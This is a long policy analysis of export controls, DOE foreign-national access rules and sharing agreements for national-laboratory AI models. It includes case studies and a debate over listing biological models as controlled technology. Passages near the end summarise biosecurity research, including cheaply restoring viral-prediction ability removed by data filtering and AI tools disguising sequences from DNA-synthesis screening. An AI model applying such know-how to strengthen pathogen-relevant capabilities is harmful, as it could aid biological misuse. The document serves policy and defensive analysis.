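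The laboratory could also apply an instruction more precisely than Anthropic could apply Lutnick's order. It knows its staff and can require users to register by name and citizenship, so it could exclude a few people without shutting out everyone. An order as broad as the June letter would still do harm. Rozenshtein warns that a control on releasing weights to foreign staff could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

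The Energy Department's authority is weaker once other organisations have copies. A university co-author or a company that helped train the model may not have to follow the department's instructions unless a contract or grant requires it. BIS could send a letter to each of them it can identify. A 0E521 entry would bind every holder of an unpublished copy at once, including the colleague in Osaka who wants to forward the file to Singapore, though BIS might struggle to enforce it abroad. The Energy Department could avoid much of this difficulty by including a right to stop further sharing in its agreements before it releases the weights.

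An order about a company's model can also affect a laboratory, because the Genesis Mission's modelling team relies on US companies' reasoning models. If a company switches off its model to comply with a letter, every laboratory tool that depends on it stops working, even for American staff. If the company keeps the model running for Americans only, the laboratory may have to prevent foreign colleagues from using it through the laboratory's own software. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every tool that calls such a model and to be ready to disable or reroute it. A laboratory working with Japan should do the same, and should test a substitute before the joint team depends on one company's model.

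## Choosing how a foreign partner gets access

After working out which rules cover its model, a laboratory has to decide how the foreign partner will use it. It can send the weights, host the model, bring the partner to the laboratory, train a model jointly abroad, or run the model itself and send only the answers. This choice can determine whether export law requires a licence. The Energy Department's own approval rules for foreign nationals can apply even when export law requires no licence.

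### Five ways to share

| Form of access | What the partner can do | What the owner can monitor or revoke | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights | Run, alter and copy the model in private | Only what the partner reports; the owner can't recall the file | Do the weights need a licence for this country and recipient? |
| Hosted access | Query the model within limits the owner sets | Every request; the owner can close the account | Is use over a network an export? |
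| Work at the US laboratory | Whatever the laboratory's computers permit | Logins and file access; the laboratory can end the visit | Does the visitor see controlled technology? |
| Joint training abroad | Everything, once training ends | Only what the agreement provides for | Were the American data, code or starting weights controlled? |
| Sending only outputs | Use the answers the owner sends | Each answer before it leaves | Is the answer itself controlled? |

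Few foreign partners need the model weights. A partner who wants a few thousand predictions can get them through an account. A partner has a better case for receiving the weights if they must train the model on data that can't leave their country, or study the model's internals.

Besides letting a partner query a hosted model, the owner may let the partner train it further on the owner's computers. This often means leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. The partner could take the adapter home, though it would do little without the original model. But the adapter stores what was learned in training, so the owner should check it like any other file. Hosting reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because BIS's older opinions and its June 2026 order to Anthropic conflict on network access.

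Inviting the partner to the laboratory can give away the most know-how, even though it looks like the most controlled option. A visitor who spends a year with the team learns how they chose the data and fixed failed training runs, which may be more valuable than the weights. If the visitor keeps their laboratory account after flying home, they have hosted access from abroad, and the laboratory has to check the arrangement again.

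With joint training abroad, the American export happens at the start, when the team sends its data, code or starting weights. If the new weights are created in Japan, for example, Japanese law applies when they leave the country, even if they are going to Illinois. The partners can instead keep their data at home and exchange only updates to the weights. Those updates can reveal something about the underlying data, so they need a review too.

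Sending only the model's outputs suits a partner who wants, for example, 20 candidate enzymes to test. This is slow, and it protects the owner only if the person checking the outputs can recognise one that is export-controlled.

### The department's approval of foreign nationals

The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), known as Order 142.3C. The department approved it on 31 March 2026 to replace a 2021 order. The new order binds contractors through their contracts, and Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that the laboratory adopted it two days later.

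The order applies when someone who is not a US citizen wants to enter a department site or use the department's information or technology. Remote use counts, so a foreign scientist with an account on a hosted model generally needs approval. Green card holders generally need it too, although the EAR's deemed export rule does not cover them.

The laboratory enters each request in a national database called FACTS, stating what the person will use, why, for which programme and for how long. A US citizen has to approve the request. The laboratory's security plan must also provide for an export-control review, so the order adds to the licensing rules. Approval lasts up to four years, or up to two if the person comes from a country on the department's sensitive list or the subject is sensitive.

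"Sensitive subjects" include those "subject to Federal regulations governing export control". Read literally, this covers almost every unpublished model, because even EAR99 items are subject to the EAR. The department more likely means subjects on a control list, but the order is ambiguous.

The order defines nationality more broadly than the export rules do. It covers birthplace and employer as well as citizenship, and applies whichever gives the strictest result. A British citizen born in Shanghai is therefore treated as a Chinese national under the order, but a dual citizen of China and the United States is exempt.

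Two other exemptions matter for models. One covers non-sensitive information that is already public or that the laboratory has documented for publication. The other covers information generated in a department-sponsored international project, if the person's country formally takes part under a government-level agreement and the participants have agreed to share the information. This second exemption could cover a model built by one of the joint teams with Japan, if the two governments' statement of intent counts as such an agreement. It wouldn't cover an older model that the American side brings to the project, because the project didn't generate it.

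This system can cover university co-authors even when their research is open. According to Berkeley Lab's *Background and Description of the Issue*, an earlier version of the order exempted universities doing fundamental research away from department facilities, but the department revoked the exemption in December 2019. Some of its offices and laboratories then began writing foreign-access clauses into contracts and grants. A professor should check the award for such a clause before giving a foreign student a copy of the laboratory's model.

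### The risk matrix

The Department of Energy uses *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) to grade research that is valuable to a competitor but falls under no export control. The latest revision took effect in April. The matrix covers six fields, including AI, biotechnology and high-performance computing, and applies only to dealings with China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea and with their nationals. Topics graded green need no extra protection, yellow ones are on a watch list, and red ones are restricted.

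An AI model's grade depends on the field it is used in. A model is yellow if it approximates yellow data or if its output would be yellow. In biology, AI for vaccine discovery and models that predict mutations for a harmless trait are green. Using AI to find chemical reactions with significant dual uses becomes yellow once the system runs in realistic working conditions. Nuclear fission isn't one of the six fields, probably because Part 810 already controls it.

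The public edition has no red column, so an outside scientist can't look up whether a model is restricted. The department treats a topic as red once the technology is mature enough to do serious harm to national interests if shared, and doesn't expect early prototypes to qualify. That approach works for a battery, which takes years to get from the bench to a factory, but is a poor fit for a model because people can use it on the day training ends.

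If a national of one of the five countries requests access to a red topic, the Department of Energy's local office must first agree to consider the request. The laboratory then explains how the access would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff vet the person, and an under secretary or their designee decides. The department exempts from this review people doing research under a user agreement at many of its user facilities, which are shared instruments and supercomputers open to outside scientists. The same person could therefore face the review as a laboratory guest but not as a facility user.

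The matrix also applies to research agreements, so a laboratory needs an exemption from an under secretary before it can sign a joint research agreement on a red topic with an organisation from one of the five countries. The matrix's appendix cites older versions of two of the relevant orders. Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* lists newer versions, 481.1F for work that outsiders pay for and 483.1C for joint research agreements.

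### Who can log in to the Genesis platform

In May 2026, only the department's own laboratories could log in to the American Science Cloud, the Genesis Mission's shared system, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026). By September, it had opened to teams with a first-phase Genesis award if they also had approval for its Model Access Gateway, which connects users to AI models. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* counts 342 organisations in the first funding round.

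Under American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, each person applies for an account, which the platform's staff review, and then asks to join a project. The project's lead scientist or a deputy approves each member. The instructions contain no nationality rule and don't explain how a foreign institute could take part. Order 142.3C presumably covers these cases, since it applies to remote access. The department confirmed that using its networks counted as access under the previous order (Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*).

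A scientist in Osaka who isn't on an award team can't yet use this route, so the laboratory would have to host the model on its own computers. The platform already has some of the monitoring a host would want if it opens to foreign partners. American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway* describes a dashboard that shows usage, requests and models, and a chat service whose use counts against the project's allocation.

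The mission's data guidance tells teams to have all digital objects reviewed, including for export control, before sharing them "outside the originating collaboration" (Department of Energy's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing*). This wording could lead a team to conclude that no review is necessary if the Japanese institute belongs to the originating collaboration, but sending the weights to Osaka is still an export.

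### What the agreement should cover

The executive order that created the mission called for standard model-sharing agreements, but the department does not appear to have published one. Morgan Lewis' note on the order, *White House Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025), advises lawyers to define rights in derivative models and limits on redistribution. Those terms are the most likely to matter once the partner has the file.

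A clause on reexport should bar the partner from passing the weights beyond a named team without the laboratory's written consent. It should also state that this consent doesn't replace a government licence, because a scientist who has the laboratory's consent may assume that no further approval is needed.

The agreement should define a derived model broadly, to include anything trained from the weights, any adapter, and any model trained largely on the original's outputs. A protein model that was harmless when it left the laboratory could fall under 1E001 after a partner trains it on a listed pathogen. But a partner who had to report every experiment might refuse to sign. A fair compromise is to require notice when the new training data concern listed pathogens or nuclear technology, and before any derived model leaves the team.

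Security terms should name the computers and people allowed to hold the file, require consent for commercial cloud storage and set a deadline for reporting a loss. The partner can also promise to delete its copies when the project ends, though the laboratory has no reliable way to check.

Publication takes the most care. The partner will want to publish papers freely, and the laboratory can usually allow this while keeping some control over the release of the weights. Restricting their release in this way probably takes the weights outside the EAR's fundamental research exclusion. If the team intends to publish the weights anyway, it would do better to settle the release plan first and leave the restriction out.

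### A protein model for an institute in Japan

A team at Argonne has fine-tuned a public protein model on 20,000 unpublished measurements of enzymes that break down plant waste. A Japanese institute wants to fine-tune it further on data from local companies, which won't let the data leave Japan. The institute therefore can't use a model hosted at Argonne and needs the weights.

The weights are very likely EAR99, because none of the enzymes is a toxin or comes from a listed microbe, so an ordinary partner in Japan can receive them without an export licence. The public model's own licence allows redistribution. The laboratory checks the institute against the government's restricted-party lists and finds no match.

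The department's order is harder to apply. It covers foreign nationals' use of department information in any format, which includes the weights, but it exempts unclassified "events and activities outside the U.S." It is unclear whether emailing a file to Japan counts as such an activity. The exemption may well have been meant for things like conferences, so the cautious course is to file access requests for everyone on the institute's team.

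One of its six members was born in China, so the order treats that person as a Chinese national. Pre-commercial enzyme design is green in the matrix, so it avoids the enhanced review. If the order applies, the member must still complete a questionnaire, and counterintelligence staff must finish checking government records on that person before access starts. The department recommends allowing 45 days. It is uncertain how far Japanese privacy law lets the institute share its employees' birthplaces, so the laboratory should ask the individuals directly.

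The laboratory should send the weights to the five approved members now and to the sixth when the check is complete. The institute must keep the file off shared drives until then. The agreement should require a new review before the institute gives the retrained model to the companies whose data it used, since they will probably expect a copy.

### A reactor model hosted for a British university

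Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a fast approximation of a company's confidential reactor simulation, trained on 100,000 simulated cases. A British university wants to use it to compare fuel designs. The company agrees to let the university use the model but not have a copy of the weights.

Hosting keeps the file in Idaho, but the project still falls under Part 810, which covers assistance as well as technology. The United Kingdom is a generally authorised destination, so the laboratory can go ahead under the usual conditions on reporting and onward transfers.

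INL might not need to report. According to a footnote in the risk matrix, the Energy Department's own exemption from Part 810 depends on federal funding and direction of the work at national laboratories. It is uncertain whether the department directs this project closely enough to qualify. Reporting takes little effort, so INL should report unless the department's lawyers confirm in writing that it doesn't have to.

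Under its ordinary computing terms, INL generally lets foreign nationals who are not under sanctions use its machines from abroad, but users promise to make their best efforts to publish their results. Results from this model could expose the company's design. It is unclear whether the promise would apply to a hosted model, so the agreement should replace it with a right for the company to review results before publication.

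Every British user also needs approval under Order 142.3C. Each approval lasts at most two years because reactor technology under Part 810 is a sensitive subject. A doctoral student with Indian citizenship should wait, because India isn't on the Part 810 list and specific authorisation may be necessary even though the student is in Britain.

The main technical risk is that the university could use the model's answers to build a copy of it. Suppose INL caps use at 2,000 queries a month for the whole university. Over two years that allows at most 48,000 answers, just under half the number of cases the model learned from. The cap has to cover the whole project, or ten users could each collect that many. Even this cap can't rule out a rougher copy, which would need fewer answers. INL should also log the inputs and look for queries spread evenly over the whole design range, because an engineer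 comparing real designs would normally cluster queries around a few candidates.

With those limits, INL should host the model for the approved users. If the university later asks for the weights, the company and the laboratory would need to make a new decision, even though Part 810 would treat the transfer much like hosted access.

### A genome model and a researcher from China

A Chinese citizen who works at an American university on a visa wants to spend a year at Argonne. She would use a genome model that the laboratory has trained further on unpublished measurements of soil bacteria, none of which are on the control list.

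A foreign partner's access can depend on the laboratory. Under a 2024 statute, the Department of Energy bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia unless they have a case-by-case waiver certified to Congress. This restriction doesn't apply to Argonne.

The weights are probably EAR99, so the researcher can see them without a BIS licence. The weights would need a licence if the model had been trained on data from a listed pathogen and fell under 1E001. In that case the laboratory could let her query the model without giving her the weights, but the dispute over network access makes it uncertain whether this would avoid the licence requirement. Giving her a published model would be simpler.

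The laboratory next grades the work on the matrix. Predicting mutations for a harmless trait is green, and the laboratory can check the restricted topics in the full edition. If it finds the work is red, her status may or may not exempt her from the enhanced review. Argonne's supercomputing centre is a user facility, so she might be exempt if she ran the model there under a user agreement, but probably not if she joined the biology group as a guest. A laboratory shouldn't choose her paperwork to avoid a review that the work clearly warrants.

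Even for a green topic, counterintelligence staff must finish checking a Chinese national before she starts, and her approval can last at most two years. Her host must understand the work and can't also be a Chinese national, even one with a green card.

The laboratory should accept her once the check is complete. It should give her an account that can run the model but not copy the weights, since her project doesn't require a copy and she may return to China with a laptop. The laboratory should close the account when she leaves and treat any request to continue from Beijing as a new one.

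### How sharing goes wrong

There doesn't appear to be a public case of a national laboratory's model reaching the wrong people abroad, but some mistakes are easy to foresee. For example, a doctoral student in Japan could retrain the enzyme model, rename it and send it to a friend in Singapore as the institute's own work. Nobody would review the transfer, because the file would no longer look American. The training log would show the mistake if it included the starting file's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one number changes. The model card, the standard description that accompanies a model, should also name the parent model. The Department of Energy gives Genesis teams a template with an entry for the underlying model.

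Updating a shared model can give a foreign partner a version that BIS never considered. Suppose BIS licenses a pathogen model for a partner in Singapore, and the laboratory puts the file in a shared folder. In March the team adds measurements of a second virus, and the folder automatically syncs the new version. Comparing the hash of the file sent with that of the version described in the licence application would show the mismatch. A laboratory that records only the model's name would miss it, because the name hasn't changed.

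The most common failure is probably overlooking a team member, because people come and go faster than agreements change. At Argonne's supercomputing centre, project leaders are responsible for maintaining user accounts, including approvals for foreign nationals (ALCF, 2026), and a busy leader may not notice that a new postdoc is using a colleague's password. Access can also outlast its purpose. In an old audit that Lobsenz reported, the department's inspector general found that 14 of 27 foreign nationals reviewed at one laboratory no longer needed their site access. The laboratory can catch both problems by comparing login records with the approvals in FACTS and the list of names in the agreement. Shared passwords are harder to spot, but logins from two cities in the same hour are a good clue.

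Finally, the partner may forget its own country's law. The institute in Japan could get BIS's permission to forward a controlled model to Singapore and still break Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which has its own licensing rules for listed technology. The American records would all look correct. Argonne would notice the problem only if the agreement required the institute to send a copy of its Japanese licence, or its written decision that it didn't need one, before forwarding the file.

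## Whether scientific models should be listed as controlled technology

BIS could end the biologist's uncertainty about the chikungunya weights by adding an entry for models like hers to its control list. Such an entry is less necessary in the nuclear rules, because Part 810 already covers algorithms and computer codes, so the debate over listing is mostly about biology.

Almost nobody arguing about whether to list scientific models writes specifically about government-trained ones. The proposals come from wider debates about biological AI tools and open-weight models, and some of the reasons behind them change when a public body owns the model.

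### List the dangerous classes

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) suggest adding biological foundation models to the European Union's dual-use control list, which covers some biotechnology items but no model weights. This is one of several remedies they raise after finding that the protein model ESM3 seems to fall outside the main safety duties in the EU's AI Act. They argue that a control list would address cross-border transfers, which the Act was not designed to cover.

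The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is more tentative. It advises the US government to consider whether narrow export controls on models with worrying biological abilities "may be justified in the future".

The best argument for listing scientific models is that an entry on the control list applies before a file leaves the country and binds everyone who holds an unpublished copy. That includes the university co-author who signed no agreement and the laboratory in Singapore that got the file from Osaka.

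There is less support for listing than the citations suggest. Qureshi and colleagues cite a joint briefing, the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*. It calls for compulsory risk assessments and international coordination on who gets access to the most advanced design tools, but not for export controls on those tools.

### Manage access by contract

An opponent of listing scientific models would probably rely on a scheme like the one in Carter and Butchello (2026), *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The scheme sorts tools into four risk levels. At level 1, anyone may have the full model. At level 2, the developer checks that the user is identifiable and belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest. At level 3, the user must also give a reason for needing the tool, and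 at level 4 a specific project, which the developer verifies. If the developer hosts the model instead of handing it over, it can apply the checks of the level below. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid the user to pass the model on.

This approach is attractive because the checks can be matched to each model's risk and changed as soon as somebody learns something new, whereas a list entry takes months or years to amend. Oak Ridge already shares nuclear codes in much this way. Contracts can also cover people whom other federal rules do not. Sokhansanj and Arnold ask what happens when private scientists combine federal models with their own laboratory work. If those scientists have to sign an agreement to get the model, it can set conditions on that work.

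But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and Carter and Butchello note that no standard licence for biological AI tools exists yet.

### Restrict the data instead

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes acting earlier, by controlling the data that make a model dangerous. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 holds the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data about how viruses behave, such as which species they infect or how they evade immunity. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than those known in nature. The controls would apply to new data that are not yet generally available, and would be lifted for a pathogen causing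 a significant outbreak.

For the most sensitive data, they favour trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where approved scientists run their code on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records. If scientists train a model there on high-hazard data, the system should stop them from taking out the raw weights. The proposal would therefore restrict weights as well, through the facility's rules.

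This approach suits a government better than a company because national laboratories and federal grants produce much of the new data. OODA Loop's *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* mentions the Genesis Mission as background to the debate, but Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their framework for biological data in general.

### Keep publicly funded models open

The case for open models comes mostly from industry and concerns general-purpose AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter, compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet and many systems in the military and federal science agencies. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites as a warning the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed because code is so easy to copy. On this view, weights are more like encryption than centrifuges,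 and closing them moves the danger to places where it is harder to see.

The argument is stronger for publicly funded science because taxpayers have already paid for the model, and other scientists can't fully check a result without running the model that produced it. But it is weaker in one respect, because the hardware controls that *The Open Weight Paradox* favors do little about scientific models.

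### Whether biological models add real capability for harm

All these positions depend on how much a biological model would help someone trying to cause harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that a design is only a prediction until somebody makes and tests the molecule.

The clearest laboratory result is from September 2025, when Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used versions of the DNA model Evo to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria and can't infect people. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A model can therefore design a working viral genome. But the team were experts who used a well-studied natural virus as a template, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a model would help an amateur.

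Most of the other evidence comes from models trained with some data left out. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 withheld many viral sequences from training as a safeguard. This would make no difference if training on viral data added nothing to what the models can do.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained copies of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some copies on a full protein database and others on the same database without viral proteins. In one test, they had each model rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

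On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest when trained on the full data, but only 0.071 higher when trained without viral data. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 in both cases. Training on viral data therefore improved the models' performance on viral proteins, and the improvement grew with model size.

Most of the loss on this test, however, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, removing viral data lowered the score by only 0.018 across nine sets of measurements, so the full model had learned very little about that family from the viral sequences.

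Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the sequences they had removed. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at ranking mutations and predicting missing parts of viral proteins. This further training cost less than $80 in computing time and, by the rule of thumb for training operations, used at most about 0.4 percent of the computation in the model's original training. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

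*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Researchers trained the model further on viral genomes, leaving out one species, and then measured how well it predicted that species' DNA. Within 50 training steps, or about 43 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, it predicted this DNA as well as it predicted harmless DNA of the kind it was originally trained on.

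Another experiment measured a property more obviously linked to harm. Some of the researchers behind the data-level proposal trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Public health agencies want the same predictions so they can update vaccines.

None of these experiments measured harm. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk for this class of model. They also tested only one design, with a single training run for each version. No public trial appears to have compared people working with and without a biological design model.

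Without such a trial, researchers argue from the steps an attacker would have to complete. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps and judge that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small gains at several steps can add up. If seven independent steps each have a 50 percent chance of success, an attacker completes them all about once in 128 attempts. If the chance at four of the steps rises to 60 percent, the attacker succeeds about once in 62. But if one step, such as growing the organism, is nearly impossible for the attacker, the overall chance stays low even with help on the others.

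Qureshi and colleagues based these judgements, which they call subjective, on ESM3's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk.

AI could also weaken a safeguard that comes after the design stage, the screening of orders by companies that make DNA. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists of known agents will miss AI-generated sequences that match nothing on them. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science*, involving Microsoft, that tested whether AI tools could disguise sequences from this screening. The team judged some of its data and tools risky enough to restrict access to them.

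The experiments justify concern about models trained to predict how changes to a human pathogen affect its behaviour. They give much less reason to control biological models in general, most of which have learned nothing about how pathogens behave.

### Whether open or foreign models already offer the same

Controlling a model does little if the recipient can download an equally good one, which is often possible for general protein and DNA modelling. The weights of Evo 2, ESM-2 and the smallest ESM3 are public, and academic users can download those of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. According to CSIS, the Evo series is among the few biological design tools with any safeguards.

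Foreign developers also make such models. The Chinese company ByteDance has released Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. The models in the ESM-2 experiment are also foreign, and partly the work of a government. Maiwald and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, used public sequences and Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. They chose not to release the weights, the withheld data or the code for retraining. An American list entry would not have affected that decision.

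There doesn't appear to be a systematic public comparison of American and foreign biological models. BIS would need one before it could say that adding a model to the control list denies foreign users a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

Models trained on unpublished measurements are different. Carter and Butchello treat new experimental data as a reason to raise a tool's risk level, because such data are scarce and can give the tool abilities that no other has. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also describes a benchmarking study in which general DNA models predicted gene activity less accurately than specialised ones, although further training might close the gap. A national laboratory that trains a public model on its own results produces this sort of specialised model.

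Even here, others may partly catch up. In one of the tests by Maiwald and colleagues, further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the filtered model's gap in ranking viral mutations, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral measurements. So withholding the sensitive data, or the weights trained on them, slows others down but doesn't stop them, and a control-list entry would have to be revised as public models improve.

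### Where a rule could draw the line

Exporters must be able to tell which weights a new entry covers. BIS could define the coverage by computation, training data, subject or tested capability, and the chikungunya model is a good test of each. The biologist's team built that model for vaccine development, using a public genome model and unpublished measurements of heat stability.

**Computation.** Whether the model exceeds a computation threshold depends almost entirely on the model the team started from. If that was the largest version of Evo 2, the total is far below BIS's old threshold of 10^26 operations and above the 10^23 that the 2023 executive order set for biology. Training on the virus measurements adds almost nothing to the total, so a model of wheat genes built on Evo 2 would get the same result. If the team had started from a small model, the total would be below both thresholds.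 *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that limits on computation work poorly for models this small.

ESM3 shows how easy it is to miscount training operations. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to its smallest version, but the developer reported that figure for the largest version, which has 70 times as many parameters. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and with the 771 billion tokens they cite, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. They worry about this version most because anyone can download it, yet it would fall well below even the lower threshold of 10^23.

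**Training data.** The laboratory can apply this test before it spends any computing time, because it already knows what data it will use. The chikungunya measurements would probably fall under one of the middle Biosecurity Data Levels, but it is unclear which. Level 2 covers the environmental stability of viruses, though for families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 includes sequences from families that cause disease in humans, labelled with the sequences' effects. That describes the measurements well, but heat stability isn't among the properties that define the level. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and say that regulators would need technical documents to turn them into usable classifications.

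They also acknowledge that the levels assume a model needs data about a virus's behaviour to predict that behaviour, yet some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If more models can do this, the strictest levels would restrict access to data that a model doesn't need.

If models were controlled by subject, a rule for models of listed pathogens would cover the team's weights without any testing, because chikungunya is on the control list. The rule would also cover a model that helps a vaccine withstand heat during delivery, along with most research on treatments for listed diseases.

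A rule that covers only models trained on listed viruses would miss some models that matter. The Evo 2 experiment found that training on related viruses improved predictions for a species the model hadn't seen, so a developer could avoid the rule by training on unlisted relatives. A rule covering whole virus families would be harder to avoid. In the protein experiment, removing a group of viruses from the training data mostly reduced performance on the families removed, which suggests that a family is about the right unit. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, and a family-wide rule would also cover many viruses that are harmless to people.

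**Tested capability** comes closest to what BIS wants to control, but testers would first have to agree on what to measure. Carter and Butchello's list of misuse scenarios includes making dangerous agents more stable in storage. The vaccine team also wants stability, but for a protein that can't infect anyone. A test of stability predictions alone can't distinguish these purposes, so the tester would have to find out whether the model also helps with a complete virus.

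The tester should also train the model further before scoring it, because a filtered model could pass the test and then regain the missing skill within days at little cost. There is also no agreed pass mark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of standard capability thresholds among the current gaps in model developers' practices.

Existing systems already classify this model differently. Under the EAR, the better reading is that the weights are EAR99 and can be shared with an ordinary partner without a licence. The closest example in Carter and Butchello's framework is a model trained on the genomes of a high-risk pathogen and validated with new measurements of what its variants do. They put that example at level 4, the highest.

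### What a narrow entry might look like

A single measure works badly, so the more promising designs combine several. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) singles out models whose developers claim worrying capabilities, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models above the 10^23 threshold. These are sensible triggers for a closer look, and the first two would be useful in an export control. A licence requirement needs a narrower test, because it can delay a project.

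One workable design would cover unpublished weights that meet two conditions. First, the developer trained them on unpublished measurements of how changes to a virus from a listed family affect its spread, severity or ability to escape immunity. Second, the weights predict those effects clearly better in tests than any published model. Laboratories could use the first condition to determine early on whether they need to run tests at all. The second would exempt models that are not clearly better than published ones, much as 4E091 was meant to do by comparing closed models with the best published one.

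This entry would not cover the chikungunya model, since its measurements concern only heat stability. A model trained on data about which variants of the same virus evade antibodies would meet the first condition and go on to testing.

The entry would still have weaknesses. BIS would have to set a numerical threshold for "clearly better". Developers would test their own models and might not try hard to find a bad result. The entry also wouldn't stop a laboratory from publishing the weights, unless BIS changed the general exclusion for published technology. Still, developers would have less to do under it than under the "capable of" wording in 2D352, because only those who had used the named kinds of data would need to test.

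A design this narrow might cover only a few models a year, but BIS has accepted small entries before, as with 2D352.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a much broader control, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

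The draft would settle two questions that American law leaves unclear. It would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or programming interface. BIS has not settled whether American controls cover such hosted access, which has been in dispute since its June letter to Anthropic.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It seems that a developer might therefore need a simplified licence for the first release of a restricted model. The EAR does not require a licence for the first upload. Unlike the American rules, the Chinese approach would give officials a chance to look at a dangerous model before it becomes public.

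If the final list keeps this exemption, American laboratories and their rivals can still download existing open Chinese models. That weakens the case for American controls on general-purpose biological models but doesn't affect the case for controlling weights trained on data nobody else has.

### What licensing would cost science and alliances

The new entry could place almost no burden on Japan. If BIS gave it the same country rules as the existing pathogen entries, transfers to Japan would need no licence, though transfers to Singapore would. If BIS instead required a licence for every country, as it did for 4E091, the joint teams would have to wait for permission before exchanging each new version of a listed model.

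Which of these happens depends largely on whether other governments adopt the same control. Members of the Australia Group discussed controls on transfers of intangible technology at their June 2026 meeting, and emailing weights is such a transfer. Many governments outside the group also use its control lists, so adding models to those lists would reach more countries than a US listing would. But an addition requires consensus among members, and there is no public evidence that the United States has proposed one.

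Allies also have to judge whether American rules will last. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on frontier AI export controls, notes that the repeal of the 2025 rule left the underlying statute and regulations in place. The June letter came while the administration was already refusing to enforce that rule. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had not published its new framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments. A Japanese ministry planning a five-year project would have good reason to want its own copy of every model it depends on, or its own model.

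Seventeen countries have meanwhile promised more cooperation by endorsing the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, an agenda for AI in government research that covers access to data and computing (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*). A precise control list could help with such plans by showing partners which models they can't expect to receive. Cautious lawyers would hold back harmless models as well if the list were vague.

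Licensing can also hinder safety work. Lawfare points out that under the arms rules, even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise a pathogen may need government approval. Many of the best-qualified testers of biological models are foreign nationals, including staff at American laboratories. Any new entry should therefore let approved testers work with the weights. Otherwise, BIS would make it harder to find out which models should be controlled.

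The alternatives also have drawbacks. A laboratory that hosts a model has to pay for computers and staff after the research grant ends, and Carter and Butchello warn that small teams with high turnover would struggle to keep checking users. Their interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the global South. Data controls would slow down vaccine researchers who now download what they need, although the exemption for outbreaks would help when speed matters most.

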